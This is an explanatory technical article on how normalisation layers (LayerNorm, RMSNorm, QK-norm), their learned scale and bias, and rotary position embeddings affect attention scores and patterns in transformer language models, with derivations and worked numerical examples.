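# How normalisation layers shape attention patterns in transformers

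## What happens to a token before attention reads it?

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The transformer's central operation is attention, which gives each token (a word or part of a word) a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. Before attention, a normalisation layer rescales the vector that represents each token. Engineers use normalisation layers to make training faster and more stable, but the rescaling also affects the weights that attention assigns.

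### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model GPT-2, for example, receives "Libertarian" as "Liber" followed by "tarian" (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025, *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*). OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and much of the research on normalisation and attention uses it. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and takes in up to 1,024 tokens at once (Radford, Wu and colleagues, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*).

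For each token in the sequence, the model keeps one vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,600 in the largest. This vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that the model looks up in a table. GPT-2 adds a second learned vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence. Meta's Llama models encode position later, by rotating the queries and keys described below.

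The vector then passes through a stack of alternating attention and feed-forward blocks. An attention block carries information from one position to another, while a feed-forward block works on each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector, and the running vector at each position is called the residual stream. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers of two blocks each, so it makes 96 additions at every position.

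### Scores, weights and the softmax

An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, each with its own learned weight matrices. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three of these matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Roughly, a position's query represents the information to look for at other positions, its key represents the information it contains, and its value is the information passed on if it is selected. These vectors have far fewer dimensions than the residual stream. Vaswani and colleagues used a 512-dimensional stream and eight heads of 64 dimensions.

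To decide how much position $i$ should take from position $j$, the head computes an attention score, the dot product of the query at $i$ and the key at $j$ divided by the square root of the head dimension:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The square root is there because dot products grow with the number of dimensions. If the entries of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_{\text{head}}$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would leave the next step with almost no gradient to learn from. That next step is the softmax, which turns the scores of position $i$ into positive weights that sum to one:

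$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The sum stops at $i$ because this type of language model can't use later positions. In practice, the model sets the scores of those positions to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. The weights $a_{ij}$ are the attention pattern. The head sums the values using these weights, and another matrix maps the result back into the residual stream at position $i$.

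One property of the softmax matters for almost everything that follows. Suppose position $i$ has three scores, 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now add 5 to all three scores. Each exponential grows by the same factor $e^5$, the sum in the denominator grows by that factor too, and the factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{s_{ij}+c}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}+c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{s_{ij}}}{e^c \sum_m e^{s_{im}}} = a_{ij}$$

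So the weights stay exactly as they were. If we add 1 to the last score only, they become 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, and the other two tokens lose weight even though their scores did not change. Any part of a score that depends only on the query therefore has no effect on the pattern, because it is the same for every key in the row, but a part that depends on the key does have an effect, even if it does not depend on the query.

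### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

The query, key and value matrices do not usually act on the residual stream directly. They act on a normalised copy of it. The older of the two common methods is LayerNorm, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton proposed in *Layer Normalization* (2016), before transformers existed and mainly with recurrent networks in mind. For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each dimension by a learned number and adds another learned number:

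$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k (x_k - \mu)^2}$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The standard deviation $\sigma$ is the divisor, and it differs from token to token. The scale $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ are parameters: training fixes them, and they are the same for every token that passes through that layer. (Implementations also add a tiny constant under the square root, to avoid division by zero.)

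Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean contributes little, and dropped it. Their RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the entries and keeps only the scale:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2}$$

Given the vector (9, 1, 3, 3), LayerNorm first subtracts the mean, 4, to get (5, −3, −1, −1), then divides by the standard deviation, 3, to get (1.67, −1, −0.33, −0.33). RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean. It divides the original vector by 5, the square root of the average squared entry, to get (1.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6). If both layers have learned the scale (1, 2, 3, 0), multiplying by it turns LayerNorm's vector into (1.67, −2, −1, 0) and RMSNorm's into (1.8, 0.4, 1.8, 0). The zero erases whatever the fourth entry held in both cases. If LayerNorm has also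 learned the bias (0, 0, 0, 0.5), its final output is (1.67, −2, −1, 0.5), and the fourth entry will be 0.5 for every token.

Doubling the original vector to (18, 2, 6, 6) changes neither result, because the divisor doubles as well. Adding 10 to every entry of the original vector doesn't change LayerNorm's result either, but it raises RMSNorm's divisor to about 14.3. RMSNorm's output before the scale is applied becomes roughly (1.33, 0.77, 0.91, 0.91), so the first dimension stands out much less.

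Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, split LayerNorm into a projection, which removes the component along the vector (1, 1, ..., 1), and a rescaling, which gives every vector the length $\sqrt{d}$. RMSNorm only rescales. In the example, which has four dimensions, both vectors have length 2 after the division. After rescaling, all tokens lie on one sphere and differ only in direction. The learned scale stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid, and *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) places its centre at $\beta$ for LayerNorm and at zero for RMSNorm.

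RMSNorm omits LayerNorm's mean subtraction, with very little loss in task performance. In one translation experiment with a recurrent network, Zhang and Sennrich obtained BLEU scores (which measure agreement with human translations) of 22.4 with RMSNorm and 22.6 with LayerNorm on one test set, and 23.7 and 23.6 on another. A thousand training steps took 501 seconds with RMSNorm and 665 with LayerNorm. Two models can translate equally well and still distribute their attention differently, so these results do not show whether the choice of normalisation affects individual heads.

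### One token at a time

Both layers compute the divisor from a single position's vector. Ba and colleagues proposed LayerNorm to avoid two problems with the earlier method, batch normalisation, which takes its mean and standard deviation from a whole batch of training examples. Batch normalisation is awkward for sequences of varying length, and its computation in training differs from its computation in use. LayerNorm uses only the current example, so its computation is the same in training and in use.

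The normalisation layer moves no information between positions. If the vector at position 7 triples in size, the normalised vectors at positions 6 and 8 do not change. Any influence on other positions has to go through attention. A change to one token's normalised vector changes its key, which changes its score, and the softmax then redistributes weight across the whole row of attention weights.

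The original LayerNorm also differs from the transformer's version in what it normalises. Ba and colleagues applied it after multiplying a layer's inputs by the weights, so scaling the whole weight matrix by ten made no difference to the result. They pointed out that this no longer holds if only the inputs to the weights are normalised, which is what transformers normally do. Normalisation controls the length of each token's vector before the query and key matrices are applied, but the matrices themselves can grow during training, and the attention scores can grow with them.

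### Before the block or after it

In the original transformer, the normalisation layer came after each addition. This is post-norm. GPT-2 and most later models use pre-norm, in which the layer acts on the input of each block:

$$\text{post-norm:}\quad x \leftarrow \text{LayerNorm}(x + \text{Block}(x)) \qquad\qquad \text{pre-norm:}\quad x \leftarrow x + \text{Block}(\text{Norm}(x))$$

Pre-norm replaced post-norm because it made transformers easier to train. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed mathematically that a post-norm transformer has large expected gradients near its output at the start of training, which is why it needs to warm up with a very small learning rate. On a German–English translation task, their post-norm model reached 8.45 BLEU without warm-up and about 34 with it, while pre-norm models trained well without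 warm-up.

Attention receives normalised vectors in both pre-norm and post-norm transformers, because each post-norm block normalises its output before passing it on. The first block of the original transformer is an exception, since it receives the embeddings directly. Post-norm replaces the residual stream with its normalised version at every step, so no token's vector can stay large for long. Pre-norm normalises a copy and leaves the stream as a running sum. Token vectors in the stream can therefore differ enormously in size, and those differences carry over from block to block, but attention receives only the normalised copies.

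### What particular models use

GPT-2 applies LayerNorm at the input of each block and again at the end of the stack. Its LayerNorm has a scale and a bias, and its query and key projections also have biases (Kamoda et al.). The first Llama models kept normalisation at the block input (pre-norm) but replaced LayerNorm with RMSNorm (*LLaMA*, 2023). Llama models compute queries, keys and values as matrix products with no bias terms (Sun, Canziani et al., *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, 2026). Most open-weight models since 2023 also use RMSNorm, including Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek (*Bug or Feature²*, 2026).

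On biases and on placement there is more variety. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, compares several families with Llama at the level of code, and the report on a small open model, *OPEN-1B* (2026), sets out its architecture in full. Together with the sources on GPT-2 and Llama, they give the following picture:

| Model | Normalisation layer | Where it acts | Queries and keys |
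|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | LayerNorm, scale and bias | block input | biases |
| Llama family (from 2023) | RMSNorm, scale only | block input | no biases |
| Qwen2 (2024) | RMSNorm, scale only | block input | biases |
| Qwen3 (2025) | RMSNorm, scale only | block input | no biases; QK-norm |
| OLMo 2 (2025) | RMSNorm, scale only | block output | QK-norm |
| Open-1B (2026) | RMSNorm | block input | no biases; QK-norm without a scale |

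QK-norm is a second normalisation inside the attention block. It applies RMSNorm to the queries and keys after the projection, just before the dot product. This stops large weight matrices from inflating the scores, a problem Ba and colleagues had pointed out. Qwen's developers said they added it to stabilise training. They also changed where the models use biases. The first models, described in the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), had no biases in most layers but kept them in the query, key and value projections, which the developers hoped would help with texts longer than those seen in training. Qwen2 kept these projection biases, and Qwen3 removed them.

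Unlike the other models, OLMo 2 has attention blocks that read the raw residual stream, and it applies RMSNorm to each block's output before adding it to the stream. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) also lists Gemma 2, Gemma 4 and Olmo 3.1 among the models that normalise block outputs, and calls this "post-norm". "Output normalisation" is a clearer term, because the original post-norm normalises the sum of the residual stream and the block output. The same paper mentions that some recent Qwen models replace part of their attention with linear attention, which has no softmax. Qwen3.5-4B does this in three out of every four layers, so the formulas above describe only the fourth.

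### Why interpretability researchers cared

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network computes by examining its weights and internal vectors. Normalisation makes this harder for attention. Without it, researchers could pass one token's embedding through a head's query matrix and another's through its key matrix, and the dot product of the results would be one exact component of the attention score between the two tokens. Normalisation also divides each side by a number that depends on everything else in the residual stream at that position, so this number can't be calculated from the token's embedding alone.

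According to Kamoda and colleagues, some researchers folded LayerNorm into the neighbouring weight matrices by absorbing its learned scale and bias, while others ignored it and one removed it from the model. Folding is exact for everything except the division, because the rest of LayerNorm is a fixed linear operation plus a constant. A common practice was to treat the divisor as a constant too. This is a fair approximation if all token vectors are about the same size, but it becomes inaccurate when a few are much larger or smaller than the rest, which nothing in a pre-norm model prevents.

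Later researchers studied what these simplifications had hidden. Brody and colleagues argued that LayerNorm changes what the attention after it can easily learn to do, though they found the effect mainly in small models and expected it to fade in large ones. Kamoda and colleagues kept the divisor in their equations for the first layer of GPT-2. They found that it works rather like an if-then condition on a token's position, and they identified it as the source of the large share of attention that the first token in a text receives.

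## How do the learned scale and bias enter an attention score?

The scale $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ of a normalisation layer act on every token before an attention head applies its query and key matrices. The scale changes how much each dimension of the residual stream counts when the head compares two tokens. The bias adds the same vector to every query in a head, which can raise or lower a key's score whatever the query token is.

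Let $\hat{x}_i$ be the vector at position $i$ after LayerNorm has subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation, but before it applies the scale and bias. For RMSNorm, $\hat{x}_i$ is the vector after division by its root mean square, before the scale. Since $\hat{x}_i$ has already been divided, the divisor does not appear separately in most of what follows.

### Folding

A head computes its queries and keys from the output of the normalisation layer:

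$$q_i = W_Q(\gamma \odot \hat{x}_i + \beta) + b_Q, \qquad k_j = W_K(\gamma \odot \hat{x}_j + \beta) + b_K$$

Here $b_Q$ and $b_K$ are the biases of the query and key projections, which are separate parameters from $\beta$. Multiplying out the bracket in the query gives a part that varies with the token and a part that does not:

$$q_i = \underbrace{W_Q\,\text{diag}(\gamma)}_{\tilde{W}_Q}\,\hat{x}_i + \underbrace{W_Q\beta + b_Q}_{c_Q}$$

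The matrix $\tilde{W}_Q$ is $W_Q$ with its first column multiplied by $\gamma_1$, its second by $\gamma_2$, and so on. LayerNorm adds $\beta$ after the scale, so $\beta$ is multiplied by the original $W_Q$. The key splits in the same way into $\tilde{W}_K\hat{x}_j + c_K$, with $c_K = W_K\beta + b_K$. Folding replaces the original parameters with these matrices and constants, and leaves the model's output unchanged apart from rounding. Kamoda and colleagues also fold the mean subtraction into the matrices, which reduces GPT-2's LayerNorm to division by $\sigma$ alone.

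Unfolded weights can be misleading because they leave out the learned scale. Suppose one column of $W_Q$ has entries around 5 and another has entries around 1. If the scale is 0.1 in the first dimension and 2 in the second, the folded entries are around 0.5 and 2, so the column that looked less important has the larger entries after folding.

### Four terms, two of which cancel

The score is the dot product of the two folded expressions, divided by the square root of the head dimension. Multiplying out gives four terms:

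$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; s_{ij} = (\tilde{W}_Q\hat{x}_i)\cdot(\tilde{W}_K\hat{x}_j) \;+\; c_Q\cdot(\tilde{W}_K\hat{x}_j) \;+\; (\tilde{W}_Q\hat{x}_i)\cdot c_K \;+\; c_Q\cdot c_K$$

The last two terms contain the key-side constant $c_K$, and neither contains $\hat{x}_j$. For a given query they add the same number to the score of every key, and the softmax ignores such a number. So the attention pattern depends only on

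$$\frac{(\tilde{W}_Q\hat{x}_i)\cdot(\tilde{W}_K\hat{x}_j) + c_Q\cdot(\tilde{W}_K\hat{x}_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The first part is the comparison term, which depends on both tokens. The second is the query-independent term, which comes from the dot product of the key with $c_Q$, a constant in the query. Because $c_Q$ is the same at every position, this term depends only on the key token.

$\beta$ can therefore affect the pattern only through the queries. Its contribution to the keys cancels in the softmax. Through the values, it adds the same vector to the head's output whatever the pattern is, because the attention weights sum to one.

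The query-independent term has several names. Kamoda and colleagues call it the self-assertion term, and an online derivation, *Attention Bias and Positional Encoding (GPT2)*, calls it a "(semi-)bias". Some papers on attention sinks use "key bias" to mean a number added to a key's score. This differs from $b_K$, which has no effect on the pattern here.

### A small head, worked through

The four-dimensional token from the LayerNorm example above had the normalised vector (1.67, −1, −0.33, −0.33), with scale (1, 2, 3, 0) and bias (0, 0, 0, 0.5). We can add a one-dimensional head with query matrix (0, 0, 0, −6), key matrix (1, 0, 0, 0) and no biases in its projections.

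The query matrix selects the fourth entry. The scale there is zero, so $\tilde{W}_Q$ contains only zeros, and the query is the constant $c_Q = -6 \times 0.5 = -3$ for every token. The key is the first normalised entry, which is 1.67 for our token, so its score is −5. Suppose the two other tokens in the context have zero in that entry, and so score 0. The comparison term is zero for all three keys, and the softmax weights are about 0.498 for each of the other tokens and 0.003 for ours. The head therefore gives our token almost no weight for every query.

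If the key projection has a bias of 10, the keys become 10, 10 and 11.67, and the scores become −30, −30 and −35. The differences between the scores are the same as before, so the attention weights are too.

A head with a working comparison term could override this penalty. If a query had a comparison score of 8 with our token and 0 with the others, the total scores would be 3, 0 and 0, and the token would get a weight of 0.91. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione, 2026) adds an explicit query-independent score to vision transformers and points out that the exponential of this score acts as a gate. In our example the gate is $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007, and it multiplies the comparison term's contribution for that token.

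The term equals $v\cdot\hat{x}_j$, where $v = \tilde{W}_K^\top c_Q$ is a fixed direction for each head. Every $\hat{x}_j$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, so the term lies between $-|v|\sqrt{d}$ and $|v|\sqrt{d}$ before the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. In the smallest GPT-2, with 768 dimensions and heads of 64, a penalty of 5 after the division requires $v$ to have a length of at least 1.44. At that minimum length, only a token whose $\hat{x}_j$ points exactly opposite to $v$ receives the full penalty.

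### Does the cancellation hold in trained models?

Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, proved algebraically that the key bias is redundant, then tested the result on RoBERTa and BART, two language models that do not use rotary positions. They set every key bias to zeros, ones, tens or random numbers between −5 and 5, and ran each model on 100 sentences from Wikipedia. No entry of the final hidden states changed by more than 0.0001. They attributed these small changes to rounding. By contrast, random query biases changed the most affected entry in the smaller RoBERTa by between 10 and 100.

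On classification tasks, the larger RoBERTa with random key biases kept its accuracy of 96.4% for sentiment and 90.6% for inference, but random query biases reduced these to 70.1% and 41.0%. Namazifar and colleagues also trained GPT-2 from scratch, and its average test loss was 2.9251 with key biases and 2.9250 without them.

The query-side results are harder to interpret. Filling $b_Q$ with large random numbers adds a large random query-independent term to every head, so the resulting damage shows that attention patterns are sensitive to this term, but not that the trained $b_Q$ had much effect. Setting $b_Q$ to zero is a fairer test of the trained bias, and it still changed some entries in the smaller RoBERTa by more than 1.

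These experiments changed $b_K$ but not $\beta$. The same proof applies to $W_K\beta$, because the two terms are added together in $c_K$. But randomising $\beta$ itself would not be harmless, because it would also change the queries and values.

### Rotary position embeddings

The cancellation requires the key-side constant to be the same for every key when the head takes the dot product. GPT-2 meets this requirement because it adds position to the residual stream, which makes position part of $\hat{x}_j$. Llama and Qwen don't meet it because they use rotary position embeddings, which *Effective Length Extrapolation via Dimension-Wise Positional Embeddings Manipulation* (2025) describes as the mainstream choice for large language models.

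A rotary embedding splits each query and key into pairs of entries and treats each pair as a point in a plane. At position $t$ it rotates pair $p$ by the angle $t\theta_p$, where

$$\theta_p = \Theta^{-2p/d_{\text{head}}}, \qquad p = 0, 1, \ldots, \tfrac{d_{\text{head}}}{2}-1$$

The base $\Theta$ is typically between $10^4$ and $10^6$, according to *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026). The first pair turns by one radian per token, and later pairs turn more and more slowly. Call the whole rotation $R_t$. Turning back by $i$ steps and forward by $j$ steps is a net turn of $j-i$ steps, so $R_i^\top R_j = R_{j-i}$, and the four terms become

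$$(\tilde{W}_Q\hat{x}_i)^\top R_{j-i}\,\tilde{W}_K\hat{x}_j \;+\; c_Q^\top R_{j-i}\,\tilde{W}_K\hat{x}_j \;+\; (\tilde{W}_Q\hat{x}_i)^\top R_{j-i}\,c_K \;+\; c_Q^\top R_{j-i}\,c_K$$

Every term now contains $j$, so nothing cancels. The fourth term involves no token at all. It is a fixed function of distance, a sum of cosines with one cosine for each pair:

$$c_Q^\top R_{j-i}\,c_K = \sum_p A_p\cos\big((j-i)\theta_p + \varphi_p\big)$$

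where $A_p$ is the product of the lengths of the two constants in pair $p$, and $\varphi_p$ is the angle from $c_Q$ to $c_K$ in that pair.

For example, suppose a head has a single pair of dimensions, both constants are (2, 0), and the other three terms are zero. Without rotation, the fourth term is the same for every key, so four available tokens would each get a weight of 0.25. With a rotation of one radian per token, the scores at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 2.83, 1.53, −1.18 and −2.80, and the weights are about 0.77, 0.21, 0.01 and 0.003. The two constants now produce a preference for nearby tokens that does not depend on the text.

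The third term becomes a preference for certain distances, and this preference varies with the query token. The second term still doesn't depend on the query token's content, but it now depends on how far away the query is, so a head may penalise a key at one distance and favour it at another. The size of these effects depends on which pairs the constants occupy. With a base of 10,000 and a head dimension of 128, the slowest pair turns by less than seven degrees over a thousand tokens, so a constant confined to that pair will behave almost as it would in GPT-2.

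*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) states that for any query and key matrices the rotary score depends on the two positions only through their offset, and the expansion shows that this holds with constants too. Rotated constants can therefore make a head favour the token ten places back, but they cannot by themselves make it favour the tenth token of a text.

Su (2023), in *The Amazing Effect of the Bias Term*, worked out this expansion for projection biases and tried it in a small experiment. He trained two language models on texts of 512 tokens, one with query and key biases and one without, and tested both on longer texts:

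| Test length (tokens) | Accuracy without biases | Accuracy with biases |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 52.4% | 52.8% |
| 1,024 | 33.2% | 51.0% |
| 2,048 | 22.9% | 45.3% |
| 4,096 | 17.9% | 39.6% |

Su plotted one layer for a single text, and the fourth term was the largest and decreased with distance. He later added a note that the results on longer texts were unstable in repeated tests, so the experiment can't settle whether such biases help models handle longer texts. The algebra alone shows that the cancellation fails, so the unstable results don't affect that conclusion.

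### Normalised queries and keys

QK-norm, which acts after the projection, breaks the cancellation in a different way. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, write the score for this kind of design as the dot product of the normalised query and the normalised key. Their formula has no biases. To see what happens to a constant, put $c_K$ back into the key and leave rotation aside:

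$$s_{ij} = \frac{u_i\cdot(\tilde{W}_K\hat{x}_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\;\text{RMS}(k_j)} + \frac{u_i\cdot c_K}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\;\text{RMS}(k_j)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the normalised query, multiplied entry by entry by any learned scales in QK-norm. The numerator of the second fraction is still the same for every key, but the head now divides it by the size of the key, which differs from token to token.

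If $u_i\cdot c_K/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ is 6, three keys have sizes 1, 2 and 3, and the first fraction is zero for all of them, then the scores are 6, 3 and 2, and the weights are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. If the numerator were −6, the largest key would get the most weight. The constant $c_K$ also changes the first fraction, because it contributes to $\text{RMS}(k_j)$.

These exceptions matter only in models where the constants are nonzero. In Llama, $c_Q$ and $c_K$ are both zero, so a rotation has no constants to affect.

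| Model | Source of the constants | What shapes the attention pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | $\beta$ and projection biases | comparison term and query-independent term |
| Llama | none | comparison term, rotated by distance |
| Qwen2 | projection biases | all four terms, rotated by distance |
| Qwen3 | none | comparison term, rotated by distance, with queries and keys normalised |

### What the scale does to the comparison

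Unlike the constants, the scale is present in all these models. It enters the comparison term twice, once through the query and once through the key. With $M = W_Q^\top W_K$, the term is a sum over pairs of dimensions:

$$(\tilde{W}_Q\hat{x}_i)\cdot(\tilde{W}_K\hat{x}_j) = \sum_{k,l} \hat{x}_{i,k}\,\gamma_k\,M_{kl}\,\gamma_l\,\hat{x}_{j,l}$$

Doubling $\gamma_5$ quadruples the product that pairs dimension 5 of the query token with dimension 5 of the key token. It doubles every product that pairs dimension 5 of one token with a different dimension of the other, and does not change the rest. Setting $\gamma_5$ to zero removes all the products that involve dimension 5. These changes affect every head in the layer because the heads share one normalisation layer.

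Doubling the entire scale multiplies the comparison term by four. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 8, 4 and 0, and the weight on the first token rises from 0.67 to 0.98. The query-independent term contains the scale only on the key side, so it just doubles when $\beta$ and $b_Q$ are unchanged. A larger scale therefore sharpens the pattern and makes the comparison term larger relative to the query-independent term. In a model without biases, QK-norm removes this effect, and only the relative sizes of the scale's entries matter, because doubling every query and key also doubles the numbers the head divides them by.

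### Scale or weights?

It is tempting to look at a trained model, find an unusually large entry in $\gamma$, and conclude that the scale causes some attention pattern. The trained function cannot support that conclusion. Take any vector $r$ without zeros and make these replacements:

$$\gamma \to r\odot\gamma, \qquad \beta \to r\odot\beta, \qquad W \to W\,\text{diag}(1/r) \;\text{ for each of } W_Q, W_K, W_V$$

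Multiplying the learned scale into the query, key and value weights leaves every query, key and value unchanged. Two models can therefore behave identically on every text even if one has a scale of 4 in some dimension and the other has a scale of 1 and weights four times as large there. The only scale the weights can't undo is zero, because it removes the information in that dimension before they act.

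The attention scores do not uniquely determine the query and key matrices. For any invertible matrix $T$ of the head's dimension, replacing $W_Q$ with $TW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $(T^{-1})^\top W_K$, and changing the biases to match, leaves every dot product the same. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, puts the redundant share of parameters at $1/(2H)$ for $H$ heads. In the smallest GPT-2, which has twelve heads per layer, each head has 98,304 query and key weights. $T$ is a 64-by-64 matrix with 4,096 free entries, so about 4% of those weights are redundant. Rotary embeddings remove most of this freedom because $T$ must then commute with every rotation, which leaves two free numbers for each pair of entries, or 64 in a head of that size.

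Morrow also notes that plain gradients avoid these redundant directions, while optimisers that use momentum can drift along them. He does not discuss normalisation layers, but the same argument should apply to the split between scale and weights. If so, the size of an entry in $\gamma$ depends on the path training took as well as the function it reached.

Experiments on $\gamma$ are still useful if they ask the right question. Suppose a researcher sets $\gamma_5$ to zero in a trained model and a head stops attending to commas. The researcher has learned that the head's pattern depends on what dimension 5 contains. But zeroing the fifth column of the folded matrices would have had the same effect, so the result can't credit the scale over the weights. (The change also affects the values. Someone interested only in the pattern of that layer has to hold them fixed, or look at the pattern before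 the change has passed through later layers.)

Halving $\gamma_5$ is also well defined, because it has the same effect in two versions of the model that differ only in how they divide the same product between scale and weights. Resetting $\gamma_5$ to 1 is not well defined, because its effect depends on the version. If the scale was 4, the reset cuts the dimension to a quarter of its strength, but in an equivalent version where the scale was already 1, it changes nothing.

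To find out whether the learned scale helped a pattern develop, researchers would have to intervene during training, for instance by comparing a model that learns the scale with one that fixes it at 1. The two models can represent the same functions, but their gradients differ. An update to $\gamma_5$ affects every head in the layer at once, while each head's own weights can change separately.

### Models without biases

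Llama-type models have no $c_Q$, so the formal query-independent term is zero. Kamoda and colleagues conclude that their split of attention into two terms cannot be applied to Llama 3 and Gemma 2. A head in such a model can still favour or penalise certain keys for every query, because, as Menary and colleagues prove, the ordinary dot product can supply whatever a query bias would contribute to the pattern, provided that the token vectors contain a constant direction.

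Suppose that every token's residual vector has the same component $m$ along some unit vector $e$, so that $x_i = z_i + m e$, where only $z_i$ varies. Without normalisation, the query is

$$W_Q x_i = W_Q z_i + m\,W_Q e$$

and $m\,W_Q e$ is the same for every token. It does exactly what a query bias would do, and its dot product with the keys is a query-independent term in all but name. Anyone who looked only at the list of parameters would see no biases and might wrongly infer that the head has no fixed preferences.

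The theorem covers attention without normalisation. With RMSNorm in front of the block, the constant part of the query becomes

$$\frac{m}{\text{RMS}(x_i)}\,\tilde{W}_Q e$$

so its strength depends on the size of the query token. Suppose every vector has a component of 10 along $e$. A query token with a root mean square of 2 brings 5 of it to the head, and one with a root mean square of 4 brings only 2.5. If the first query gives a certain key a penalty of 5, the second gives it a penalty of 2.5, and among three otherwise equal keys its weight rises from 0.003 to 0.039. The substitute is exact only if all query tokens have the same divisor. With LayerNorm, $e$ must also differ from the direction (1, 1, ..., 1), which the mean subtraction removes.

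The keys also contain the constant direction. It adds $m\,\tilde{W}_K e/\text{RMS}(x_j)$ to each key, and because this term varies with the key token's RMS, it does not fully cancel in the softmax. In a head where $\tilde{W}_K e$ is zero, the direction reaches the queries but not the keys.

In models of this kind, the average query is a rough substitute for $c_Q$. A key's average score over many queries equals its dot product with the average query, provided that all the queries can attend to the key and no rotation is applied before the dot product. Herr and colleagues found that the query-independent score they had added to vision transformers came to approximate this average score, more closely in deeper layers. However, $c_Q$ can be calculated from the weights alone, while the average query must be estimated from a sample of inputs and may vary with the sample.

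## What does dividing each token by its own size do to the scores?

A normalisation layer divides each token's vector by a measure of its size, so each attention score depends on two divisors, the query token's and the key token's. The query's divisor changes how strongly a head distinguishes between keys, while the key's divisor raises or lowers that key's score relative to the others.

Scaling up a token's whole vector does not change its attention scores, because the divisor grows by the same factor. The divisor matters when the vector grows in directions that the head does not use. A head in the smallest GPT-2 compares keys along at most 64 directions of a 768-dimensional residual stream, but the divisor depends on nearly everything in that stream.

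### Where the divisors appear

Let $y_i$ be the vector at position $i$ just before the division: the residual vector itself for RMSNorm, and the residual vector minus its mean for LayerNorm. Writing $\sigma_i$ for the divisor in both cases, $\hat{x}_i = y_i/\sigma_i$, and the part of the score that shapes the attention pattern becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\left[\frac{(\tilde{W}_Q y_i)\cdot(\tilde{W}_K y_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j} + \frac{c_Q\cdot(\tilde{W}_K y_j)}{\sigma_j}\right]$$

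The comparison term is divided by both the query's divisor and the key's, while the query-independent term is divided only by the key's. Kamoda and colleagues write the first-layer scores of GPT-2 in this form. Rotary embeddings leave the divisors in place, because rotating a vector does not change its length. In a model such as Qwen2, where two more terms survive, one is divided by the query's divisor and the other by neither.

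### The query's divisor

For a given query, the divisor $\sigma_i$ is the same for every key. If it doubles while the head's reading of the token stays the same, every comparison score in the row halves. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the weights change from 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The divisor works like a softmax temperature, which divides all the scores and flattens the weights as it rises. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the length of the query as an inverse temperature, because a longer query gives a sharper pattern.

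In a model without biases, this is the only effect of the query's divisor. Menary and colleagues prove that a small rescaling of the query alone never changes which key scores highest.

In GPT-2, changing the query's divisor can change which key gets the most weight, because the query-independent term does not shrink along with the comparison term. Suppose one key has a comparison score of 4 and a query-independent score of 0, and another has 0 and 3. The totals are 4 and 3, and the first key gets 73% of the weight. If the query's divisor doubles, the totals are 2 and 3, and the first key drops to 27%. If it doubles again, they are 1 and 3, and the first key gets 12%. As the divisor grows further, the pattern approaches the one the query-independent term would produce alone.

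A Llama head has no query bias, so a very large query divisor pushes its attention pattern towards equal weights. This holds even if a constant component of the residual stream acts as a query bias, because the divisor shrinks that component too.

### The key's divisor

Take two tokens in a four-dimensional model with RMSNorm and a scale of 1 in every dimension. Token A is (2, 2, 2, 2) and token B is (2, 14, 0, 0). The head reads only the first coordinate and multiplies it by a number, the effective query. Without normalisation the tokens tie for every query, because both have a 2 in that coordinate. With normalisation they don't:

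| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Divisor | 2 | 7.07 |
| First coordinate after division | 1 | 0.283 |
| Score with an effective query of +4 | 4 | 1.13 |
| Weight | 95% | 5% |
| Score with an effective query of −4 | −4 | −1.13 |
| Weight | 5% | 95% |

The difference comes entirely from the 14 in B's second coordinate, even though the head never reads that coordinate. The 14 makes B's divisor large, which brings B's score close to zero. That score is the lower of the two when the query is positive, so B gets almost no attention, but it is the higher of the two when the query is negative.

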